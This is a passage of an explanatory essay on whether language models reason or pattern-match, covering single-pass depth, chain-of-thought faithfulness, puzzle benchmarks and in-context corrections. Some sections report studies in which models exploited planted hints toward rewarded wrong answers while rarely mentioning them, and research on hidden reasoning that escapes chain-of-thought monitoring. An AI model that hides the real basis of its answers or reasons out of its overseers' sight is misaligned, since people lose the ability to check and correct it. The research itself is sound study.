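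Depth could still matter for problems of human size that have no known shortcut. One example is iterated squaring, which Li and colleagues also tested. You square a number, divide the result by a fixed number, keep only the remainder, and repeat. Cryptographers have used this to make "time-lock puzzles", because if the numbers are large, nobody knows how to finish much sooner by using more computers at once. If each squaring takes at least one layer, an 80-layer network can't do a thousand of them in one pass. A person couldn't do them in their head either, but could on paper, and AGI has to match what people can do with paper.

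The theorems also don't show what networks will learn. An 80-layer network is deep enough to use the pairing method, but it might never learn the method in training. Researchers have to test trained models to find out what they can do in a single pass.

### How hard a problem can a model solve at once?

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports September 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of problems without a chain of thought. The researchers told the model to begin its reply with the final answer and not to plan or check anything. In 31 of the sets, the whole answer was a single token. The researchers confirmed that the model wrote no hidden reasoning before answering.

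| Type of problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| Chains of lookups | 100% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 15% |

Some of these problems are hard enough that Kahneman's friend would have to stop walking to solve them. Even if language models have only System 1, as Gurevich and Blass concluded, the tests show that they can do many things in a single pass that people can do only slowly and with effort.

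The chains of lookups had up to ten links, and each link gave the starting point for the next, like finding an employee's boss's boss's boss. Ten links don't prove that the model did ten operations in a row, because it could have combined the links in pairs, as with the swaps, and finished in four rounds.

The researchers also added filler to the questions, a list of ascending numbers unrelated to the problem. Listing the numbers up to 500 raised the score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The model processed the numbers in parallel because they were part of the question, so they allowed more calculation but no more sequential steps. This suggests that the model had failed some problems because it could not do enough calculation in parallel, rather than because it had too few sequential steps. The new wording may instead have acted as a cue to answer more carefully.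 Filler made no clear difference on several other tasks, and on one it lowered the score.

The researchers summarised the results as a time horizon, which is the length of problem, measured by how long people take, at which the model would be right half the time. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on an assumption about longer problems. The model got at least 98 per cent of answers right on ten sets of problems, and there were few long problems to show where it would start to fail. A curve fitted to the real results gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with so much uncertainty that there was no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of problems, which would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that the model would get them all wrong. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

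One reader objected that the model might well solve some two-hour problems, and that it has no well-defined horizon. This seems right, since the horizons for individual tasks ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen to more than two hours for detecting sabotage in another AI system's actions. The overall horizon also falls sharply, to about a minute, if the model has to be right 80 per cent of the time instead of half, with or without the imaginary problems.

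*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar result using only mathematics problems. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, without writing out its steps Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the figure was at most about six minutes.

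A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may have a short solution. Students spend much of their time on ideas that don't work, while someone who recognises the type of problem can go straight to the solution. Devlin says mathematicians find proofs in much this way. Some of the science and school questions also test mainly knowledge, and since the tests are public, the model's training data may include some of the answers.

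Even so, the results support part of the sufficiency view. A model can solve many problems in one pass that most people can solve only by explicit reasoning, so people's need for written steps on a task doesn't show that a machine needs them too. But the model failed most of the Sudoku and KenKen puzzles, where each number you fill in limits the others, even though they take people only minutes. These puzzles may require more steps in sequence than one pass allows, or the model may not have learned a good method.

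### Why models are getting better at this

Part of the improvement comes from better text prediction. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model has lower perplexity. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of eight means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. The blogger draganover (2026) gathered more evidence of the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

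Someone who holds the sufficiency view could say they would expect this, because predicting text is a clear case of learning patterns, and models that get better at it need written steps for fewer problems. But writers often give a result without the working, and one way for a model to predict that result is to learn to do the missing steps inside a single pass. So lower perplexity could mean that a model has learned more patterns, more reasoning or both. Larger models also tend to have both lower perplexity and more layers, so the link alone doesn't show which of these helps.

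### Reasoning in hidden states

Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a network's design also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A looped transformer increases its depth by running the same layers several times before it chooses a token. With 40 layers and four loops, it can do as many operations in a row as an ordinary 160-layer network while storing only 40 layers' worth of weights. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes Ouro, a family of open models in which researchers can change the number of loops. Astra is also reportedly a looped transformer, according to draganover. If so, its results may be weaker evidence of what an ordinary network can do in one pass.

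A looped transformer with a fixed number of loops has a fixed depth, so the theorems about TC⁰ still apply. If the number of loops can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, the network is deep enough to track the five cups by pairing.

Another method, called latent chain of thought, keeps the intermediate steps but doesn't put them into words. Normally a network's last layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the program uses it to choose one token and then discards it. In latent chain of thought, the network takes the list itself as its next input. This can carry much more information, since choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while the list may contain thousands of numbers. As Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) explain in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, a few hidden states can replace many written tokens,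 which makes the model cheaper to run but leaves no text for people to read.

Each hidden state adds another pass through all the layers, just as a written token does. Merrill and Sabharwal explain the benefit of written tokens similarly, describing each one as a kind of state that the network carries forward. The extra depth comes from feeding results back into the network, whether or not they are in words. Words may still work better for long chains of steps, because a token is always exactly one symbol, while small errors in the numbers of a hidden state can build up.

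Researchers can sometimes read hidden reasoning by training a second program to detect particular information in the hidden states or to translate the states into text. Ferreira and colleagues compared how well several such methods detected a model's reliance on a hint when it answered mathematics and general questions. Success depended more on the type of task and on how much of the model's internal activity the method had access to than on whether the model had reasoned in words.

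### What makes reasoning explicit?

Explicit reasoning combines working in sequence, where later steps use the results of earlier ones, with stating those steps. People usually do both, at least on long problems, but a network can work in sequence without writing out its steps. Llama 3's three groups of attention heads work this way, and a latent chain of thought could continue for hundreds of steps without producing any text.

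Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed a measure of the difference called opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes as the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret, such as written text. If we count every written token as readable, an ordinary language model has a low opaque serial depth even when it reasons for hours, because it never does more than one pass without writing a token. A model with a latent chain of thought has a much higher opaque serial depth because all its hidden passes count.

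The case that human-level AI needs to work in sequential steps is much stronger than the case that it needs to state them explicitly. If the usual assumptions about TC⁰ are right, a system that can handle problems of any length must be able to take more steps for longer problems and remember the results. But the theorems don't show that these steps must be in words or apply logical rules. Someone who thinks pattern recognition corrected by language is enough can accept the need for steps and reply that each one is still an act of recognition, as in Rumelhart and colleagues' account of multiplying on paper.

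When you multiply 23 by 78 in your head, nobody else can see the steps, but you can usually say what they were. Most people would call this explicit reasoning, so reasoning seems to count as explicit if the thinker could state the steps. By that standard, a network that reasons in hidden states might also qualify, but only if it could accurately report its intermediate results when asked. Even if hidden steps turn out to be enough to solve a problem, other people can check written ones, which is the advantage Smolensky saw in explicit rules.

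## Is a model's written reasoning logic or pattern matching?

Written steps let other people check a model's reasoning, but only if the model used those steps to reach its answer. A model can reach an answer some other way and then write steps that fit it. Even when it does use the steps, they can be full of mistakes. It can also repeat a memorized solution and fail when the numbers in the problem change.

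Calling a model's chain of thought "logic" means making three separate claims: that the text causes the answer, that its steps are valid, and that the model can still reason correctly when the names, numbers or setting change. The third claim matters because logical validity depends on the form of an argument, so the argument that Socrates is mortal works just as well for Plato. Researchers have tested all three claims, and models do better on some than on others, largely because of how developers train them.

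### How developers train a reasoning model

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It gave a base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The attempts differed because the program picks each token partly at random. A simple check rewarded an attempt if the final answer was right or the code passed its tests. Attempts also earned a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the correct markers.

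The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group:

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. The algorithm changes the weights to make the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. It also limits how far the model can drift from an earlier version of itself.

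DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became common at one point in training, often before the model went back over a step. The scores are now out of date, since later models have proved new theorems, but few companies have described their training in such detail.

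This training gave R1-Zero no rules of inference or worked examples to imitate, which supports the learned reasoning view. But R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text included answers written by OpenAI's models.

The reward also depended only on the final answer and the format. A chain of thought that reached the right answer despite a bad step got the same reward as a sound one. Such training favours valid steps only to the extent that they make right answers more likely, and it doesn't favour readable steps. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the text easier to read and the answers slightly worse.

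### Does the text cause the answer?

The most direct test is to cut a model's chain of thought short or insert mistakes, then let the model finish. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts earlier experiments of this kind in which the final answer often stayed the same. On those questions, the model evidently didn't need the text. This is less surprising now that GPT-6 Astra can solve many competition problems in one pass. A model can't do without the text in the same way when a problem needs more steps than one pass allows.

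Researchers can also add a cue that affects the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When a cue changed R1's answer, the chain of thought described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

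Anthropic got lower figures with a wider range of hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues used six kinds, including one that hid the answer in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

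The Anthropic researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models on problems where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer and the wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), R1 was tested on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps harmful hints are mentioned more often because they conflict with the rest of the working, while helpful ones fit in without comment. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign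 is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

These studies show that a chain of thought can leave out a cause of the answer, but the reasoning it does contain may still have influenced it. A judge may be influenced both by the sound arguments in her written opinion and by a dislike of the defendant that she doesn't mention. The hints in these studies were also very easy to follow. In 2025, the evaluation group METR repeated the experiment with hints that took some work to use, and found that the models nearly always did this work in their chain of thought. The easy hints are a concern for people who want to catch a model cheating, but the harder ones are more informative about whether models reason.

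In Anthropic's best-known example of a false explanation, the model wrote no chain of thought. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated that the sum was somewhere in the low nineties. Another used only the last digits, because a 6 and a 9 always give a 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

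The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave a plausible but false explanation. But it wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer the way a chain of thought, which comes first, can.

### Are the steps valid?

A large model may write dozens of pages of loose English that readers can interpret in different ways before it answers. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on mazes. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), the group solved each maze with A*, a standard search program. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always picks the most promising, judging by the steps taken so far plus the distance to the goal. It can print a line whenever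 it adds a square to the list or finishes with one. This printout, or trace, served as the chain of thought. Another program could replay a trace and catch any illegal step, such as exploring a wall.

Some networks trained on mazes and solutions alone. Others also trained on the correct trace for each maze. For the last group, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze came with a trace from an unrelated maze. The table shows how often networks trained on 500,000 mazes without loops found a legal route to the goal.

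| Training data | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The networks trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did slightly better on familiar mazes than the networks trained on correct traces. The gap was much larger when the researchers trained networks on a looped type of maze. Those trained on shuffled traces scored 89.1 per cent, while those trained on correct traces scored 56.2 per cent. The researchers got broadly similar results by fine-tuning an existing model with eight billion weights.

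It isn't clear why irrelevant text helps. The extra tokens may give the network more room to calculate in parallel, as lists of numbers seem to have done for GPT-6 Astra. They could also carry information in a form that the checking program can't read. Consistency seems to matter, because when the researchers shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the shuffled share grew. A trace from the wrong maze also still contains some general information about mazes. Whatever the reason, a model can benefit from writing text before its answer even when the text makes no sense as an argument.

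Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions raised the accuracy of the network trained on correct traces on looped mazes from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent. But the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. You might expect this from a reward that ignores the steps, although validity stayed at about 98 per cent on the loop-free mazes. The standard is also strict, since a single illegal step makes the whole trace invalid, and some traces run to thousands of tokens.

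The trace may matter unusually little in mazes, because a network might find much of the route without it. In long multiplication the written results matter more. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the working had little effect on accuracy. Then replacing whole numbers with special tokens that mean nothing to a reader worked even better than the original text on five-digit multiplication. The model had to store the numbers, but not in a form that people could read.

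*State over Tokens* (2025), like Merrill and Sabharwal, treats the chain of thought as the stored state of a calculation. Generalizing from findings like these, it warns that the tokens may not do what their English meaning suggests. On this account, "therefore" might mark a real inference or might do nothing. So steps that look valid are weak evidence of logic, and a model may be able to solve a problem even when its written steps look invalid.

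### Does the skill survive new names and numbers?

If a model has memorised solutions, changing the details of a problem should make it less accurate. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. One problem was to work out how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days, with the added remark that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points for the weakest models and by 17.5 for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

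Kambhampati's group made a more drastic change to a test in which a model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. They kept the rules but renamed the terms, so "pick up", for instance, became "attack". The group reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones. Among earlier language models, the best score was 62.6 per cent on the ordinary problems and below 5 per cent on the renamed ones.

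By this measure, o1-preview's skill was much more general than that of earlier models but still depended heavily on familiar words. People also do much better on Wason's card puzzle when it is about underage drinking, so requiring a perfect score on disguised problems would hold models to a higher standard than people meet.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Researchers can also make a problem bigger without changing its rules or wording. In the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. You can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, you move the top seven to the spare peg, then move the largest, then put the seven back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take seven moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

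Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. In one, red and blue checkers have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. In another, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The last involves stacks of blocks. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. The table shows roughly the size at which this drop began for three of the puzzles.

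| Puzzle | Size | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 or 8 disks | 127 or 255 |
| Checkers | 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River crossing | 3 actors and 3 agents | 11 |

Near this point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. In the Hanoi and checkers puzzles, putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped. The Apple researchers concluded that the models can't reliably carry out exact procedures, and questioned whether their reasoning generalises.

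In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he credits mostly to Claude Opus, Alex Lawsen objected that the experiment partly measured how much text models could output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they didn't want to make the answer too long. The river puzzle also has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models received zero for not solving unsolvable versions. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

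Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the largest towers from a revised version of their paper, and their main findings held. Models still failed to get three pairs across, which takes only 11 moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, long before any limit on output length. A model that made a mistake about once every 40 moves would get through the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time. So its error rate wasn't constant, and something about the larger puzzle made each move harder.

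"The Illusion of Thinking" suggests that a model's success depends partly on how familiar the puzzle is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in the river-crossing puzzle. Larger versions of the river puzzle are probably rarer on the web. This is the paper's best evidence for pattern matching, but it isn't conclusive, because each Hanoi move follows from a simple routine, while the river puzzle requires a search among many possible crossings.

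The programs are consistent with the failed lists of moves. A program for 15 disks shows that a model can state the method in general form, or at least reproduce a program that somebody else wrote. The lists show that it can't carry out the method step by step for hundreds of moves. The Apple researchers don't accept programs as evidence of reasoning, and compare the model to a student who uses software in an integration exam. Their objection is fair for familiar puzzles, whose solutions are all over the internet, but it would be weaker if a model could write a program for a problem that wasn't in its training data.

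### Why accuracy falls so suddenly

A sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't show that a model has reached the end of what it has memorised, because a careful reasoner that makes occasional errors would collapse in the same way. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that accuracy falls gradually if a model really follows a procedure and abruptly if it matches patterns. Their own arithmetic doesn't support this distinction, because small errors compound over many moves. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of Tower of Hanoi moves right would solve eight disks 77 per cent of the time, ten disks 36 per cent and 12 disks 2 per cent.

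Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more detailed explanation. At each step of a long, repetitive task, attention has to pick out a few relevant tokens from a great many similar ones. It inevitably gives a little weight to wrong tokens, and these small errors add up as the text gets longer. The model outputs a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. In the simplest case of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

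*1 − e^(−1/(rc²))*

where *r* measures how noisy the model's attention is. The next table compares this with constant, independent errors, with both set to give 63 per cent at length 100.

| Length of task | Errors that build up | Constant, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster, even though the method never changes. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, such as reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts to three reasoning models. The formula usually fitted well, and better than assuming constant errors, but it failed completely on one task. They also found some signs that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. So noise doesn't explain every failure, but a sudden collapse in accuracy is not by itself evidence of memorised patterns.

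### What models could do in 2026

Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided complete failure. On the water-jug puzzle, where you measure out an exact amount by pouring between two jugs, every model was perfect up to the third level, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth, and none passed the fifth. Most models began to fail at the third level of a logic puzzle that asks which statements must be true for a long list of conditions to hold, but GPT-5 Pro was still perfect at the sixth. A model with a general skill of exact reasoning ought to do about equally well across the puzzles, but these models didn't. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if the model ran out of tokens, so some of Lawsen's objections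 apply here too.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a test that no model could have memorised. A hidden circuit takes a row of 0s and 1s and outputs a single 0 or 1. It has many terms, each with its own switch and three inputs chosen at random from a shared set of 12. A term is on if its switch and all three inputs are 1. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of terms are on.

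The model receives the first terms and 32 example rows, in which the next term's switch is always on and all later switches are off. It has to work out which three inputs the next term uses. Suppose five known terms are on in one row, but the output is 0. Five is odd, so the output would be 1 if the next term were off. The next term must therefore be on, which means all three of its inputs are 1 in that row. Each row rules out some of the 220 possible combinations until only one is left.

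Each inference here is simple, but there are many of them. With 127 known terms, about half of the switches are on in each row, so the model has to check around 2,000 terms without losing count. The table shows how many problems OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved, with and without the ability to write and run code.

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
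|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code were server errors. The circuits were random, so the models couldn't have found the answers in their training data, and the programs had to follow the rules in the prompt. This largely answers the objection about students and software. Both models could turn an unfamiliar problem into a correct general procedure, which is a good part of what people mean by reasoning.

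To find out whether the benefit came from writing the code or running it, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models solve one step with code and then stopped them from running any more. The models still had the working program and its output, and three chances to revise their answer, but they did no better than guessing. They had the procedure but couldn't carry it out at that length without running code.

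### Would it matter if it were all pattern matching?

Even if a model's answers depend on its written steps, those steps are valid, and its skill survives any change of names, numbers or setting, someone could still say that it only recognises which step usually comes next. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that such imitation is a form of reasoning because it can produce new information. That seems right as far as capability goes. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on how anyone came to think of it. For example, Poincaré's mathematical insight on the omnibus was true even though it came to him without an argument.

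One real difference would be reliability. Cyc's inference engine applies a rule the same way every time, whereas a model that recognises each step will occasionally make a mistake. But AGI only has to match people, who also make mistakes and cope by checking their work and using computers.

Another difference is that an engineer can read an inference engine's rules and prove in advance that it will never draw an invalid conclusion. With a network that has passed every test so far, the engineer has only that record to rely on. This matters a great deal if one mistake could be disastrous, but it isn't a difference in what the system can do.

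For capability, then, the difference between logic and very good pattern recognition is the error rate, which running code can reduce. But when Sol went from 3 per cent to a perfect score with 127 known terms, an interpreter carried out the steps, and people had designed all its rules.

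## Can a model use a correction given in words during a conversation?

Suppose a system has grouped whales with fish because of their shape and habitat, and a user tells it, "A whale is a mammal." The system could repeat this sentence perfectly and still have learned almost nothing. For the correction to work, the system has to do four things:

- It draws the consequences, so it now expects whales to breathe air and nurse their young.
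- It leaves everything else alone. Whales still live in the sea, even though most mammals live on land.
- It carries the correction over to dolphins, which it had grouped with fish for the same reasons.
- It refuses false corrections, such as "a whale is a plant".

The sufficiency view needs all four together. A test that uses only true corrections can make a system that believes everything it hears look good, and a test that uses only false ones can do the same for a system that never changes its answer.

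### How the input can outweigh training

A correction given in a conversation becomes part of the model's input for every later token, although the model's weights don't change. If a user says that a whale is a mammal and later asks how whales breathe, attention can carry "mammal" from the correction to the word "whales" in the question, and later layers can use the two together. Lake and Baroni's network learned what "dax" meant in a similar way, from examples in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning. The correction is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it.

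A correction may conflict with what the model learned in training. Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by reversing labels. For example, they showed models favourable film reviews labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones labelled "positive", then asked for the label of a new review. They scored answers by the usual meanings, so a model that fully adopted the reversal would score 0. Across several tasks, the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, while small models' scores changed little. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same effect of size in other families of models. Newer small models still often fail to follow reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B eight reversed examples, and it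 followed the reversal on about 52 per cent of film reviews, no better than chance.

These corrections were given by example, not in words, and the models didn't have to work out any further consequences. But the results show that a prompt can outweigh training if the model is large enough. Whether it should depends on what the user intends, and the examples alone don't make that clear. The user might be setting up a game in which "negative" means good, or might have mixed up the labels. Training to follow instructions made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow the reversed labels.

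### From "mammal" to "breathes air"

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) ran an experiment similar to the whale example in *TAXI*. They asked Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, to imagine that something belonged to a different category, for example that a cobra was a kind of dog, and then asked multiple-choice questions about its properties, such as whether it barks. They tested the model on 976 of these changes and 19 people on a sample of them.

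| | Model without the sentence | Model with the sentence | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties that should change | 14% | 47% | 86% |
| Properties that should stay the same | 78% | 91% | 91% |

The sentence more than tripled the model's score on the properties that should change, but people still did nearly twice as well. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a current model would probably do much better. The second row is an easier test than the whale example because it covers only properties that the old and new categories share. With the whale, a system must retain the fact that it lives in the sea, although most mammals don't. In TAXI, the imaginary cobra should take on every listed property of dogs, and a system that treated whales this way might predict that they have legs.

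In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) described 110 categories of animals and objects in short articles. They replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about animals. For example, if gruds are a type of abmes, and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony. Gemini 1.5 Flash drew such conclusions better with the articles in its prompt than after training on them.

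Some categories remained very hard even with the articles in the prompt. For these, the articles gave only the parent category, which is also all the user says about the whale. For other categories, further facts about gruds could have hinted at the answer, so the model may have relied partly on association. A user who corrects a model about whales has an advantage over these researchers, because the model has already learned a great deal about mammals.

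A system can't deduce from "a whale is a mammal" that dolphins are mammals too. It has to notice that it called dolphins fish for a reason that has just turned out to be bad. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) examines a related step, in which a model has to extend a new fact about birds to sparrows. It finds that both category membership and similarity affect what models infer. Similarity would help with dolphins, which look like whales, but relying on it alone could also lead a model to classify sharks as mammals.

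### Corrections that apply only sometimes

Before chatbots were common, Murty, Manning and colleagues corrected a network that judged whether restaurant reviews were favourable (*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, 2022). One correction, or "patch", was "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". It should affect a review that calls the tacos the bomb, but not a report that police found a bomb in the restaurant.

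They added two parts to the network. A gate estimates the probability *g* that the patch's condition holds, and an interpreter makes a new prediction from the text and the rest of the patch. The system then mixes the new prediction with the original one:

*final prediction = g × new prediction + (1 − g) × original prediction*

Suppose the network originally gives the taco review a 20 per cent chance of being favourable, and the interpreter gives it 95 per cent. If *g* is 0.9, the final prediction is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20, or 87.5 per cent. For the police report *g* should be close to zero, which leaves the original prediction almost unchanged.

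In controlled tests on restaurant reviews, the system was right every time a patch applied and changed no other predictions. The researchers also tried putting the patch in front of the review without adding any parts to the network. On patches that specified the verdict, the network was then right 68.7 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent without the patch. It also changed more than a third of the predictions it should have left alone.

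The gate is a small piece of built-in logic. Its designers chose the "if ... then" form, and the network learned from examples how to tell when a condition holds. The comparison is only weak evidence that current models need such a gate, because the network it tested was much smaller and had no general training in following instructions. The gate also checks only whether a patch is relevant, so it would apply a relevant patch even if the patch were false.

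Giving a reason for a correction might help a model apply it more widely. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen and others, 2021) found that explanations helped simulated agents learn about relations and causes, but the agents received them during training, while their weights were still changing. Explanations in a prompt can be less useful. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025), Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues showed models wrong answers to mathematics problems alongside right ones. On average, the models did better without explanations of what had gone wrong.

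### Good corrections that models don't use

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and a full solution if there was one. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the explanation.

The feedback helped a lot, mostly in the first few rounds. On the 2024 AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 per cent with detailed explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best were 15 to 25 per cent short on the AIME and 3 to 8 per cent short on the science questions in GPQA. On each of four tests, 62.8 to 100 per cent of the errors Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made came from not using good feedback.

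The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems. A model that fails a hard problem despite a good hint may also be unable to solve it, as many students would be. That explanation fits the multiple-choice results less well. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, has four options per question, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt at the latest. This requires only very simple deduction (if it isn't A, B or C, it must be D), but the models often went back to the same one or two options.

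Jiang and colleagues couldn't explain this. Models were no more likely to keep giving wrong answers after correction when they were confident or when the topic was familiar, and different models kept getting different questions wrong. It helped to have a model write 25 answers and to discard any it had already tried, but this didn't close the gap.

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with harder problems on GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5 made better use of feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all the models still had much room for improvement. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash twice received precise criticism of its mathematics and gave the same wrong answer each time.

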